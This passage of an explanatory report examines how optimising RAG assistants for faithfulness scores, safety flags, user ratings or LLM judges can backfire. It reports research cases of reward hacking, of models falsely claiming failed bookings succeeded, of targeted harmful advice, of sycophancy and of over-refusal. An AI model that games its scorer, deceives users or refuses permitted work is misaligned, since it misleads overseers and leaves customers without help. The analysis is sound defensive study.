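The problem is partly due to how GRPO assigns credit. It makes all the sentences in an answer more likely or less likely together, depending on the whole answer's score. Among the sentences in the original models' answers whose likelihood it would have changed, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0 percent of those that were copied, 75.5 percent of those that were well supported, informative and written by the model rather than copied, and 58.8 percent of those that were vacuous.

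The alternative that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), gives each sentence its own credit. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, vacuous or unsupported. Otherwise its credit depends on the checker's probability p that the passages support it:

credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

This is 0 when p is 0.5, about 0.58 when p is 0.75, and 1 when the checker is certain. ASC then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight sampled answers.

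A small example, adapted from the paper, shows the difference. Answer A has two good written sentences and one copied one, all supported, so it scores 1. Answer B has two good written sentences and one unsupported one, so it scores 2/3. GRPO subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, while ASC does the same with the credits of the six sentences. If the checker is certain about every sentence, the training adjustments are:

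| Sentence | GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| A's two good sentences | +1 | +0.71 |
| A's copied sentence | +1 | −1.41 |
| B's two good sentences | −1 | +0.71 |
| B's unsupported sentence | −1 | −1.41 |

GRPO makes the copied sentence more likely and two good sentences less likely. ASC reinforces all four good sentences and neither of the others.

With ASC, Qwen3.5-9B copied 28.6 percent of its words on ASQA, wrote answers of 81 words, almost never refused and kept its exact match at 44.9. The researchers tested all four models on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. Across these 20 combinations of model and question set, the median drop in the error rate among written sentences was 38 percent, and the median rise in supported written sentences per answer was 46 percent. On 250 questions, human annotators who didn't know which model had written each sentence found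 24.8 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported with ASC and 33.2 percent without it.

A team choosing by the plain faithfulness score would have released GRPO with a KL penalty over ASC, though human annotators preferred ASC's answers. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the score was 83.5 for the original models, 90.6 for ASC and 92.7 for GRPO with the penalty. When annotators compared 75 pairs of answers from the two methods, they preferred ASC's in 28 and GRPO's in 14, and the rest were tied.

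ASC's copy test detects only word-for-word matches, so a close paraphrase counts as written rather than copied, although ASC produced fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of the 20 combinations. Pham and colleagues trained no model larger than 9 billion parameters, and they trained each model only once with each competing method.

For customer support, the most serious weakness is that ASC gives no credit for declining to answer. Models trained with it answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly refused. In 181 such cases, the LLM judge usually preferred the refusal, and ASC won 32.3 percent, counting a tie as half a win. An assistant trained this way might well answer questions about returns even when the retailer's help pages don't cover them.

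### Adding a measure of correctness

Faithfulness can be a useful training signal when it is a small part of a larger one. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia in several steps and answer short factual questions. Most of the reward, with a weight of 1, came from matching a known correct answer. The rest, with a weight of 0.05, came from a second model that judged whether the reasoning after each search properly used what the search had found. The second model checked this intermediate reasoning, whereas Pham and colleagues' score checks the finished answer.

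| Reward | Faithfulness of reasoning | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.608 | 0.431 |
| Faithfulness added after the first pass through the data | 0.697 | 0.447 |
| Faithfulness added from the start | 0.766 | 0.433 |

The figures are averages over seven sets of questions. Adding faithfulness late improved both measures. Adding it from the start produced the highest faithfulness score but almost none of the gain in correct answers. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a form of reward hacking. Performance also fell when they raised the weight above 0.05.

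The improvement in exact match is modest, but it shows that optimising for faithfulness does not have to make answers worse. Here, a separate reward for correct answers limited how much the model could gain just by scoring well with the faithfulness judge. A support team rarely has a known correct answer to a live question, so it would need a fixed set of test questions to do the same.

### Answers with nothing to contradict

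Pham and colleagues' score requires the passages to support each sentence. Under the looser definition, which only penalises contradictions, a system can raise its score even more easily by retrieving nothing. In Bal and Puhan's experiment, faithfulness rose too much without passages to be sampling noise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.965 to 0.990, while the best retrieval strategy's interval ended at 0.922. Bal and Puhan describe the answers produced without passages as coherent but generic statements about biomedicine that did not address the question. If the metric had required support, such statements would have scored close to zero, since an empty context supports nothing. Bal and Puhan also acknowledge that the same model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote and judged the answers, which could have inflated all the scores.

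The metric failed badly only when there were no passages at all. The experiment showed no sign of a milder effect when retrieval was poor, even though irrelevant passages give an answer less to contradict. The strategy that fetched the most irrelevant material scored 0.897 for faithfulness, the same as the basic strategy, and the one that missed the most evidence scored 0.893. Bal and Puhan suggest that faithfulness stayed high whatever the retriever returned because their prompt told the model to use only the passages.

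### The same shortcuts without training

The training experiments show which answers get high faithfulness scores. An answer gets the same score whatever method produced it, but the experiments don't show how often a search over prompts would find these high-scoring answers.

Selection alone can increase copying. When Pham and colleagues kept the highest-scoring of eight answers from an untrained model, the share of copied text rose for every model and every set of questions they tested. The retailer would see the same effect if it generated several answers to each customer and sent the one its checker scored highest.

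Changes to the rest of the system can also raise faithfulness while correctness falls. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, built four complete RAG pipelines and tested them on document collections of five sizes. With about 5,000 documents, the "standard" pipeline scored 0.739 for faithfulness and 0.163 for exact match, while the "max-reliable" pipeline scored 0.916 and 0.101. At all five sizes, the standard pipeline was less faithful than the two more elaborate ones but matched more of the correct answers. A fourth pipeline, designed for speed, was worst on both measures, so faithfulness and correctness don't always move in opposite directions.

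Levy and colleagues warn that a faithfulness score can rise trivially if answers and passages both become vaguer, and that a model may give safer, less specific answers when its passages are noisy. They did not measure how specific the answers were. The evidence is thin because the generation test had only 56 questions, and the difference in exact match at the smallest size is about three answers.

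None of these studies used a program to rewrite prompts to raise a faithfulness score and then counted the copied sentences, refusals and missing facts. The closest evidence on prompts is Wahi's example of a prompt that imitated its judge's vocabulary, but that judge was not scoring faithfulness.

Still, each shortcut takes only one line of a prompt: "Use the wording of the help pages", "Answer in one sentence", or "If you are not certain, refer the customer to the help page". A sensible engineer might write any of these. If the first raised the retailer's score by 0.06, as in the RAGTruth calculation, an average prompt would go from 0.80 to 0.86. The best of 20 ordinary prompts scored 0.853 on average in the earlier example, so the copying prompt would score highest more often than not.

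The retailer can check for these changes without training anything. It can count copied words with a text comparison, and test for vacuous sentences by running the checker once more with the question in place of the passages. It can also count the supported sentences in each answer that the assistant wrote rather than copied. This count tends to fall when an assistant copies, shortens its answers or declines to answer, even as the faithfulness score rises.

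## What happens when risk flags and user ratings are the target

The retailer may also want to reduce how many answers its safety filter flags. Suppose 400 of its last 10,000 answers were harmful, for example because they told customers to keep using a phone with a swollen battery. The filter flags 80 percent of the harmful answers and mistakenly flags 10 percent of the rest. That makes 320 correct flags and 960 false ones, so only a quarter of the 1,280 flagged answers are harmful. For now, the filter only records its flags and doesn't block any answers.

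If a new prompt lowers the number of risk flags, the assistant may be giving fewer harmful answers, but it may also be answering fewer questions or wording harmful answers in ways the filter misses.

| Change | Harmful answers | Good answers | Refusals | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 9,600 | 0 | 1,280 |
| Half of the harmful answers become good ones | 200 | 9,800 | 0 | 1,140 |
| New wording halves the share of harmful answers the filter catches | 400 | 9,600 | 0 | 1,120 |
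| The assistant declines whenever its answer would be flagged | 80 | 8,640 | 1,280 | 0 |

A team that judged the three changes by flags alone would put the only one that improves the answers themselves in last place. The filter wrongly flags a tenth of good answers, so even an assistant that never gave a harmful answer would get about 1,000 flags. A total far below 1,000 must therefore come at least partly from refusals, harmful answers the filter missed, or fewer false alarms.

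No real prompt could pick out exactly those 1,280 questions, but "Do not discuss batteries, chargers or repairs" might come close. The retailer would lose 960 good answers and still give the 80 harmful ones that the filter missed. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a refusal.

### Over-refusal

Researchers call the rejection of harmless requests over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programming question that contains a violent word. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to safety training, in which developers pair harmful requests with refusals. The model learns to associate refusal with the harmless wording in those requests as well as the harmful parts. This may not be the full explanation, since *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*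 (2026) notes that existing work gives limited insight into why models refuse harmless requests even after training on correct labels.

Some safety methods reject far more harmless requests than others. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested several on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding, and on harmless prompts with sensitive keywords. One established method often rejected 10% or more of the harmless requests, while the paper's proposed method rejected almost none.

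The best production figures come from Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of a model that plays fictional characters in social chats. In conversations with internal testers, false refusals rose above 30 percent in versions 5 and 6 and ended at around 20 percent. In conversations with users, they fell from over 20 percent to under 5 percent. Nie and colleagues credit the recovery to tracking false refusals in every version, which let them correct over-cautious safety tuning.

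None of these results comes from a search over prompts, but such a search could also produce over-refusal, because a safety filter will rarely flag a reply like "I can't help with that."

### Why blocked answers hide the filter's mistakes

If the retailer lets the filter block the answers it flags, customers never see those 1,280 answers, so nobody can click thumbs-up on them or show that they were right. Some customers complain about the 80 harmful answers that got through. The team therefore hears many reasons to make the filter stricter and few to relax it.

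This is the problem of selective labels, in which a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. In the example from *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), a lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models whose scores determine which outcomes people observe, and describes learning only from the accepted cases as the naive solution.

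Retraining can then reinforce the filter's errors. If the team treats every blocked answer as harmful, 960 of the 1,280 training examples from blocked answers will be mislabeled. The new filter will block more harmless battery advice, which the team will then label harmful too. Leaving out the blocked answers doesn't solve this, because the filter then learns nothing about the kinds of answer it blocks.

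De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here. These corrections usually give extra weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones, but if the filter blocks every answer about batteries, there are no such cases to weight.

The remedy is to have people review a random sample of the blocked answers. The retailer's reviewers can read a blocked answer, whereas a lender can't observe a loan that was never made. In a random sample of 200, reviewers would find about 150 good answers, and the estimated share of good answers would usually be within 6 percentage points of the true share. The sample has to be random because reviewing only the cases that customers dispute would reintroduce selection bias.

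If the prompt makes the assistant decline, the team has no blocked answer to read. The team has to run a sample of the declined questions through the old prompt and review those answers, without showing them to customers.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

A refusal gets a perfect score on a flag count but scores no better than a wrong answer on ordinary accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that accuracy scores encourage models to guess, since a guess might be right and loses no points if it is wrong. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They point out that the same incentive applies to RAG systems whenever a search fails to settle the question.

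They propose a penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the assistant's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − λ(1 − p)

Answering beats declining when this is above 0. Rearranging gives p(1 + λ) > λ, or

p > λ/(1 + λ)

With no penalty, the assistant should always answer. It should be at least 50 percent confident when λ is 1, 80 percent when λ is 4 and 90 percent when λ is 9. (The paper pairs a threshold of 75 percent with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

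The retailer can use the rule to decide whether to decline the 1,280 flagged questions. Three-quarters of the flagged answers are good, so the break-even penalty λ is 3. When λ is 1, answering everything scores 9,600 − 400 = 9,200, and declining the flagged questions scores 8,640 − 80 = 8,560. When λ is 4, answering everything scores 8,000 and declining scores 8,320. Declining reduces the flag count to zero in both cases, even though it makes the assistant worse when λ is 1 and better when λ is 4.

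Kalai and colleagues note that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, which differs between applications. The retailer could set a low penalty for questions about store hours and a high one for questions about batteries.

Choosing a penalty doesn't make a model follow it. In an experiment reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 27B was not told when to decline, and it tended to do so only when its confidence fell below about 39 percent. That would be the right threshold for a penalty of roughly 0.6. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the prompt. *CalibraRL* (2026) instead trains RAG models to avoid both wrong answers and unnecessary refusals, measuring confidence by the average probability of the words in an answer.

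### A test of three commercial products

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, applied this scoring rule to RAG products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. In August 2026, they gave each product the same 1,000 web documents and asked it 1,000 short factual questions, three times each. Three LLM judges from different model families graded the answers, and all three agreed on 98.9 percent of them.

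| Product | Correct, all questions | Declined | Correct when answering | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 4 | Score, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Google Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but their refusal rates differed more than fiftyfold. Although Gemini had the highest overall accuracy, OpenAI's product scored highest at every penalty tested, and Gemini came last at a penalty of 9. The ranking is less certain than it looks, because at a penalty of 4 neither OpenAI's lead over Gemini nor Gemini's lead over CustomGPT.ai was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

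Part of Gemini's loss came from 18 questions that the documents didn't answer. The scoring rules counted any answer to these as wrong, even a true one, because it must have come from the model's memory. Gemini answered in 53 of 54 attempts, OpenAI's product in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9.

CustomGPT.ai declined 289 questions whose answers were in the documents, about 87 percent of all its refusals. In 258 of those cases its search had returned no sources, so declining was sensible, but the customer still didn't get an answer that the company had on file. A team that saw only the refusal rate might loosen the prompt instead of fixing the retriever.

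The study by do Rosario and colleagues could not test what would happen with private documents, because its questions concerned public facts, which a model may know without looking them up. The researchers hypothesize that a product that never declines would invent answers about contracts or medical records. They used a single English set of short-answer questions, and the 18 unanswerable ones resulted from accidental gaps in the documents, which they found while checking them. They told the OpenAI and Google products to decline when the documents lacked an answer, but CustomGPT.ai's product never received that instruction.

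All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, although their product did not win and they released their records. They compared finished products at a single point in time, so the study doesn't show how refusal rates change when a team optimises a score.

### User ratings

Using customers' ratings as a target causes problems of its own, though ratings might act as a counterweight to flags because few people give a thumbs-up to a refusal. The main evidence for these problems comes from training models on ratings.

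In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open models on ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

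In another scenario, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them and gave harmful advice only to them, and its results on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change. The experiments show that an average rating can hide serious harm to a small group. They don't measure how often this would happen with real customers, because Williams and colleagues designed these users to be exploitable.

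The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out to ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

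OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the release, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release tests didn't cover sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the positive results. It changed the system prompt on April 27 to reduce the damage and began restoring the old version the next day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI released several changes together, so its explanation doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings.

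A live experiment at Meta gives a clearer measurement. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a "Love" reaction, then used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on "Love" | "Love" reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
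|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, and the most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye before they had finished. Both optimised versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Across ten earlier models, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with actual reactions. It also correctly predicted that reactions would rise in the experiment, but more reactions no longer meant more helpful answers. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

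Nie and colleagues found similar biases in thumbs-up data. Users rarely reward a clarifying question, even if it leads to a better answer later, and they often click thumbs-up during a friendly farewell. Ratings also vary with the subject and with how satisfied the user already was. They concluded that models predicting these ratings are unsuitable as a direct training target, and used the models only to help rank candidate replies for the training data.

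These biases come from how people rate answers, so they could mislead the retailer even if it only changes prompts. A prompt that tells the LLM to end every answer with a warm goodbye might get more thumbs-ups than one that tells it to ask which model of headphones the customer bought.

Ratings are also scarce. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1 percent of messages received a "Love" reaction. At that rate, 10,000 answers would produce about 10 reactions, and a 28 percent increase would add about 3, which is no more than typical random variation. If the retailer chose the best of 20 prompts this way, it would mostly be selecting for luck. It can still use thumbs-down ratings to decide which conversations to read, since OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

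## Prompt tuning against an LLM judge

A prompt optimiser needs a score for every prompt version it tries. The retailer has no correct answers on file for most of its customers' questions, so the score usually comes from an LLM judge.

### One round of optimisation

Suppose the retailer gives an optimiser its current prompt and 1,000 past questions. Designs differ, but a typical round has six steps:

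1. The assistant answers the questions using the current prompt.
2. The judge scores each answer and explains its verdict.
3. A language model reads the answers that failed and diagnoses the cause. It might write, "The assistant promises free return shipping, which the refund page doesn't mention."
4. A language model turns the diagnosis into an edit, such as "Give the cost of return shipping only if the help pages state it."
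5. The assistant answers the questions again with the edited prompt, and the judge scores the new answers.
6. The optimiser keeps the edit if the score has held steady or risen. Otherwise it goes back to the old prompt.

Testing an edit takes far more tokens than coming up with it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that, in a run on 100 test cases, diagnosing the failures, drafting the edit and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, while running the evaluations took about 45 million. A team can save money by testing each edit on fewer questions, but chance then has a larger effect on the result.

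### GEPA, TextGrad and MIPROv2

Three widely used optimisers differ mainly in how they come up with new prompts and which ones they keep.

In GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), a language model reads the reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs from a sample of runs, describes the problems in words, and proposes and tests changes to the prompt (*GEPA*, 2025). GEPA also maintains a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts for which no other prompt does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. If one prompt handles refunds best and another handles warranties best, GEPA can keep both and combine what worked in each.

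*TextGrad* (2024) is modelled on neural network training, in which a gradient shows how to adjust each of the model's numbers to reduce the error. TextGrad replaces the gradient with written criticism and works backwards, from the evaluation to the answer and then from the answer to the prompt (*Can Textual Gradient Work in Federated Learning?*, 2025). *PersonaAgent* (2025), which uses TextGrad to personalise assistants, includes the text of the request for improvements. The request gives a language model the input, the output and the criticisms of the output, and asks it how to improve the input. Another request then produces the new prompt.

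MIPROv2 writes its candidates at the start. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024) describes the original MIPRO, which drafts a set of instructions and collects sets of worked examples. A statistical model then estimates which instructions and examples are most useful, and the search uses those estimates to choose combinations to try. The final choice depends on a separate set of validation questions. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) ran MIPROv2 with 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples, or 324 possible pairs.

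All three optimisers can use known answers instead of an LLM judge. If a judge provides the score, its mistakes can enter each optimiser at a different point.

| Optimiser | Source of new prompts | Likely effect of a judge's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | A model's written diagnosis of past runs | A prompt that fools the judge on one type of question can stay on the frontier |
| TextGrad | Criticism of the answers | A mistaken criticism can become an instruction |
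| MIPROv2 | Drafted instructions and worked examples | A bad answer that the judge passed can become an example to imitate |

### When good answers fail

A bad answer that the judge passes never reaches the model that diagnoses failures, so the fault stays. If the judge fails a good answer, that model tries to diagnose a fault that doesn't exist, and the resulting edit may remove something that worked.

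*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an AI agent that reviewed a contract and correctly flagged an illegal 36-month initial term with automatic renewal. The judge failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon in the same clause. An optimiser using this verdict as feedback would tell the agent to pay more attention to punctuation.

Such verdicts become a larger share of the failures as the assistant improves. Suppose the retailer's judge catches 80 percent of bad answers and wrongly fails 5 percent of good ones. For 1,000 questions, the list of failures would look like this:

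| Bad answers | Bad answers on the list | Good answers on the list | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 40 | 32 | 48 | 60% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 75% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. In the first row, the optimiser mostly works on real faults. In the last, three-quarters of the answers it works on are good ones that the judge wrongly failed, so further edits will mostly adapt the prompt to the judge's mistakes. The retailer could have someone read the failed answers after every few rounds and stop the search when most of them look fine.

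Tuning can stop early without losing much performance. In one set of experiments by Singhal and colleagues, most methods reached about 90 percent of their final performance within the first five of 15 rounds.

### Three incidents in production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* is also the most detailed account of automatic prompt optimisation in production. Its only author, Vansh Wahi, also wrote the framework paper on weights, selection and prompts. The report, from September 2026, covers several months of work with ten test suites, nine on legal and commercial documents and one on code quality.

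The suites have between 9 and 100 cases each, and most have fewer than 20. All the agents and judges came from one model family, the pass rates come from single runs, and outsiders can't reproduce the work because the systems are private. The agents check documents against rules rather than answer customers' questions. The report can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

In some suites, the agent had to explain why a clause broke the rules, and an LLM judge compared its explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge relied too much on standard phrases. In one case, the agent and the reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement. The reviewer objected because the document was the wrong type of contract, and the agent because the contractor didn't control the outcome. Both reasons were sound, but the judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked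 the expected phrase.

The optimiser found this weakness without any hint from the team and changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Wahi doesn't say how many cases this involved. None of the ten suites is the right size to give a pass rate of 23.1 percent, so the figure must cover part of a suite or several suites together. If it means 3 cases out of 13, we can't conclude much from the exact size of the jump. Some of the original failures may have been unfair, as with the revenue target, in which case the old score was too low. But with the preamble in place, a poor explanation could pass because it contained the right words.

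The retailer could see the same effect if its judge tended to trust answers that mention a source. A prompt that told the model to begin every answer with "According to our returns policy" would then score higher, even if the rest of the answer was wrong.

**The missing rubric.** In another incident, in an early prototype, the optimiser was rewriting the prompt of a judge that rated software projects from 1 to 5. It tried to bring the judge's ratings closer to those of expert reviewers. At the start, they differed from the experts' ratings by 0.96 points on average.

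The optimiser proposed replacing the scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose instead of ratings. The software that read its output couldn't find any numbers, so it silently filled in a 3 for every rating. The average error fell to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder prompt.

A constant can beat a judge that knows much more, as an invented example shows:

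| Project | Experts' rating | Judge's rating | Constant rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Average error | | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This judge ranks the projects correctly but scores each one exactly one point too high, which would be easy to correct. The constant has half the judge's error, even though it contains no information about the projects.

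Wahi's account of how the mistake was found is inconsistent. According to the text, a human audit found it, but a table lists the incident among the automatic rejections.

Faults in the scoring software can also cause a good prompt to be lost. After one edit, an agent returned correct findings as a list instead of in the expected format, and the scoring script crashed. Depending on how the software handles errors, such a crash either stops the run or gives the prompt a score of zero.

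The retailer would have a similar problem if its software left answers the judge failed to process out of the average score. A prompt could then raise the average by making the most difficult answers too long for the judge to process.

In the last incident, the judge worked correctly, but some of the labels were inverted. Human reviewers had decided whether contract clauses broke the rules, and a program converted their decisions into labels. The program labeled a clause as compliant whenever its record lacked a particular piece of text, even if the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules.

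One agreement lacked tax clauses that were mandatory in its jurisdiction, but the program had labeled it compliant. The agent correctly pointed out the omission. The judge followed the label and marked this as a false alarm, so the optimiser tried to fix it by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The deletion made the agent worse at its job while raising its score.

A more accurate judge would not have helped, because the error was in the answer key. The retailer could have the same problem if it cut its return window from 30 days to 14 and updated the help page but not its test answers. The assistant would correctly say 14 days and fail the test. The optimiser might then add "The return window is 30 days" to the prompt, and customers would get the wrong answer even though the retriever had found the right page.

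In both the rubric and the label incidents, software replaced a missing value with a plausible one without reporting it. If it had recorded the value as missing, the optimiser would not have had a false score as its target.

People can also corrupt feedback on purpose. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, found that manipulated feedback endangers prompt optimisers much more than manipulated queries do. The choice of metric also affected how safe the resulting prompts were. A company that feeds public ratings straight into an optimiser lets strangers influence its prompt.

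### Prompts that are stricter than the task

An optimiser can also raise an accurate score while worsening something the score doesn't measure. Singhal and colleagues studied this with IFEval-Hard, a set of 148 writing tasks whose requirements a program can check, such as a limit of 300 words. They selected tasks that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts, then had optimisers rewrite the prompt for each task.

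The PrefPO paper compares its own method with TextGrad. In PrefPO, an LLM judge compares answers produced by two prompts, picks the better answer and explains its choice. A language model then uses the explanation to rewrite the losing prompt. The judge never sees the prompts, so it can't favour one for sounding sensible.

Both optimisers often made the requirements stricter than necessary. Where a task required at least 50 sentences, TextGrad's prompt required exactly 65. Another task called for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, with a set phrase at the end. TextGrad's prompt grew to 4,002 characters and banned apostrophes, contractions, quotation marks and accented letters. PrefPO's prompt had 350 characters and passed just as reliably.

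Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking, which they define as adding unnecessary restrictions to make an answer more likely to pass. The restrictions take too many forms for a simple program to detect, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each prompt added restrictions on structure or format beyond the official requirements. GPT-4.1 judged each prompt three times, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

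| Prompts | Flagged as hacked | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | Average length compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | 0%, by selection | 1 |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 times |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% | 4.7 times |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% | 14.7 times |

GPT-4.1 flagged 19 of the 148 original prompts, although no optimiser had changed them. Some of the original prompts contain instructions that don't correspond to any official requirement. For example, one is a request for business ideas for developing regions, with an instruction to respond in English. The program doesn't check the language, so GPT-4.1 flagged the instruction as a possible hack. Singhal and colleagues therefore advise readers to focus more on the differences between the rates than on the rates themselves.

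The difference between the two optimisers is large, but its exact size is uncertain. No person checked GPT-4.1's flags. Its three votes were unanimous for 83 percent of TextGrad's prompts and 91 percent of PrefPO's, but consistent votes can still be wrong. TextGrad's prompts were also about three times as long as PrefPO's, so they had more room for an instruction that looks like a restriction. All three researchers work for Distyl AI, the company that developed PrefPO.

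Some extra restrictions do little harm, such as asking for 280 words when the limit is 300, which is a sensible safety margin. Other restrictions remove useful answers, as "Answer in one sentence" would for the retailer. A program that checks only the official requirements can't distinguish between the two kinds.

### Earlier work on in-context reward hacking

In 2024, two groups showed that a language model can exploit an evaluator without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because the feedback acts through the model's context, the text it reads.

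*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, a study led by Alexander Pan, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic as engagement rose.

The other group, led by Jane Pan, studied self-refinement, in which a model revises its work in response to feedback from another copy of itself. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of the model acted as the judge, giving comments and scores from 1 to 10. Another acted as the author and revised each essay five times, and the judge scored each new version. Three human annotators later graded every version using the same rubric, without seeing the discussion that produced it.

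With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The human scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For style, depth and detail, they levelled off after one revision or declined.

The judge's memory of earlier rounds seems to have mattered, since the same model gave scores close to the human ones when it scored each essay without seeing the earlier versions. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was clear when both saw the same history, but not statistically significant when one saw more than the other. They suggest that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the rubric in the same way.

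The problem was milder with GPT-4. Its scores were still too generous, but the human scores rose in the later rounds. The study tested only these two models, both now old, so it is weak evidence about how the effect changes as models improve.

The experiment gives the retailer a reason to have the judge score each answer afresh, without seeing earlier drafts or criticism. Some optimisers don't fully separate writing from judging. In Wahi's system, a language model reviews each proposed edit and can send it back up to three times, and the model that writes the edits has access to every earlier objection. Wahi warns that an edit accepted on the third attempt may only be better at satisfying the reviewer.

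Wahi points out in the framework paper that a mistake in one round of self-refinement may affect only a single answer, while a mistake in a saved prompt carries over to later answers. But a team can read a saved prompt, compare it with earlier versions and restore an old one.

### Evidence that optimised prompts work

Prompt optimisers often produce real improvements. The best evidence comes from tests with known answers on questions that the optimiser hasn't seen.

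Singhal and colleagues tested four optimisers on nine sets of reasoning problems, such as counting objects and working out what a pronoun refers to. For each set, the optimisers had 50 training questions, and the researchers split the remaining questions equally between choosing the best prompt and testing it. GPT-4o answered the questions, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| Prompt | Average accuracy on test questions |
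|---|---|
| Existing prompt without examples | 0.713 |
| Existing prompt with three worked examples | 0.829 |
| PrefPO without labeled training questions | 0.839 |
| TextGrad | 0.850 |
| GEPA | 0.870 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.873 |
| PrefPO | 0.875 |

(An LLM judge graded the answers for TextGrad. The other optimisers' answers had to match the correct one exactly.)

All the optimisers did much better than the prompt without examples, but they improved on the prompt with three examples by at most about 5 percentage points. On the pronoun questions, the three-example prompt beat every optimiser, scoring 0.856 against 0.818 for PrefPO and 0.698 for GEPA. A stronger model, GPT-5, improved the prompts, so part of the gain may come from that model rather than the search.

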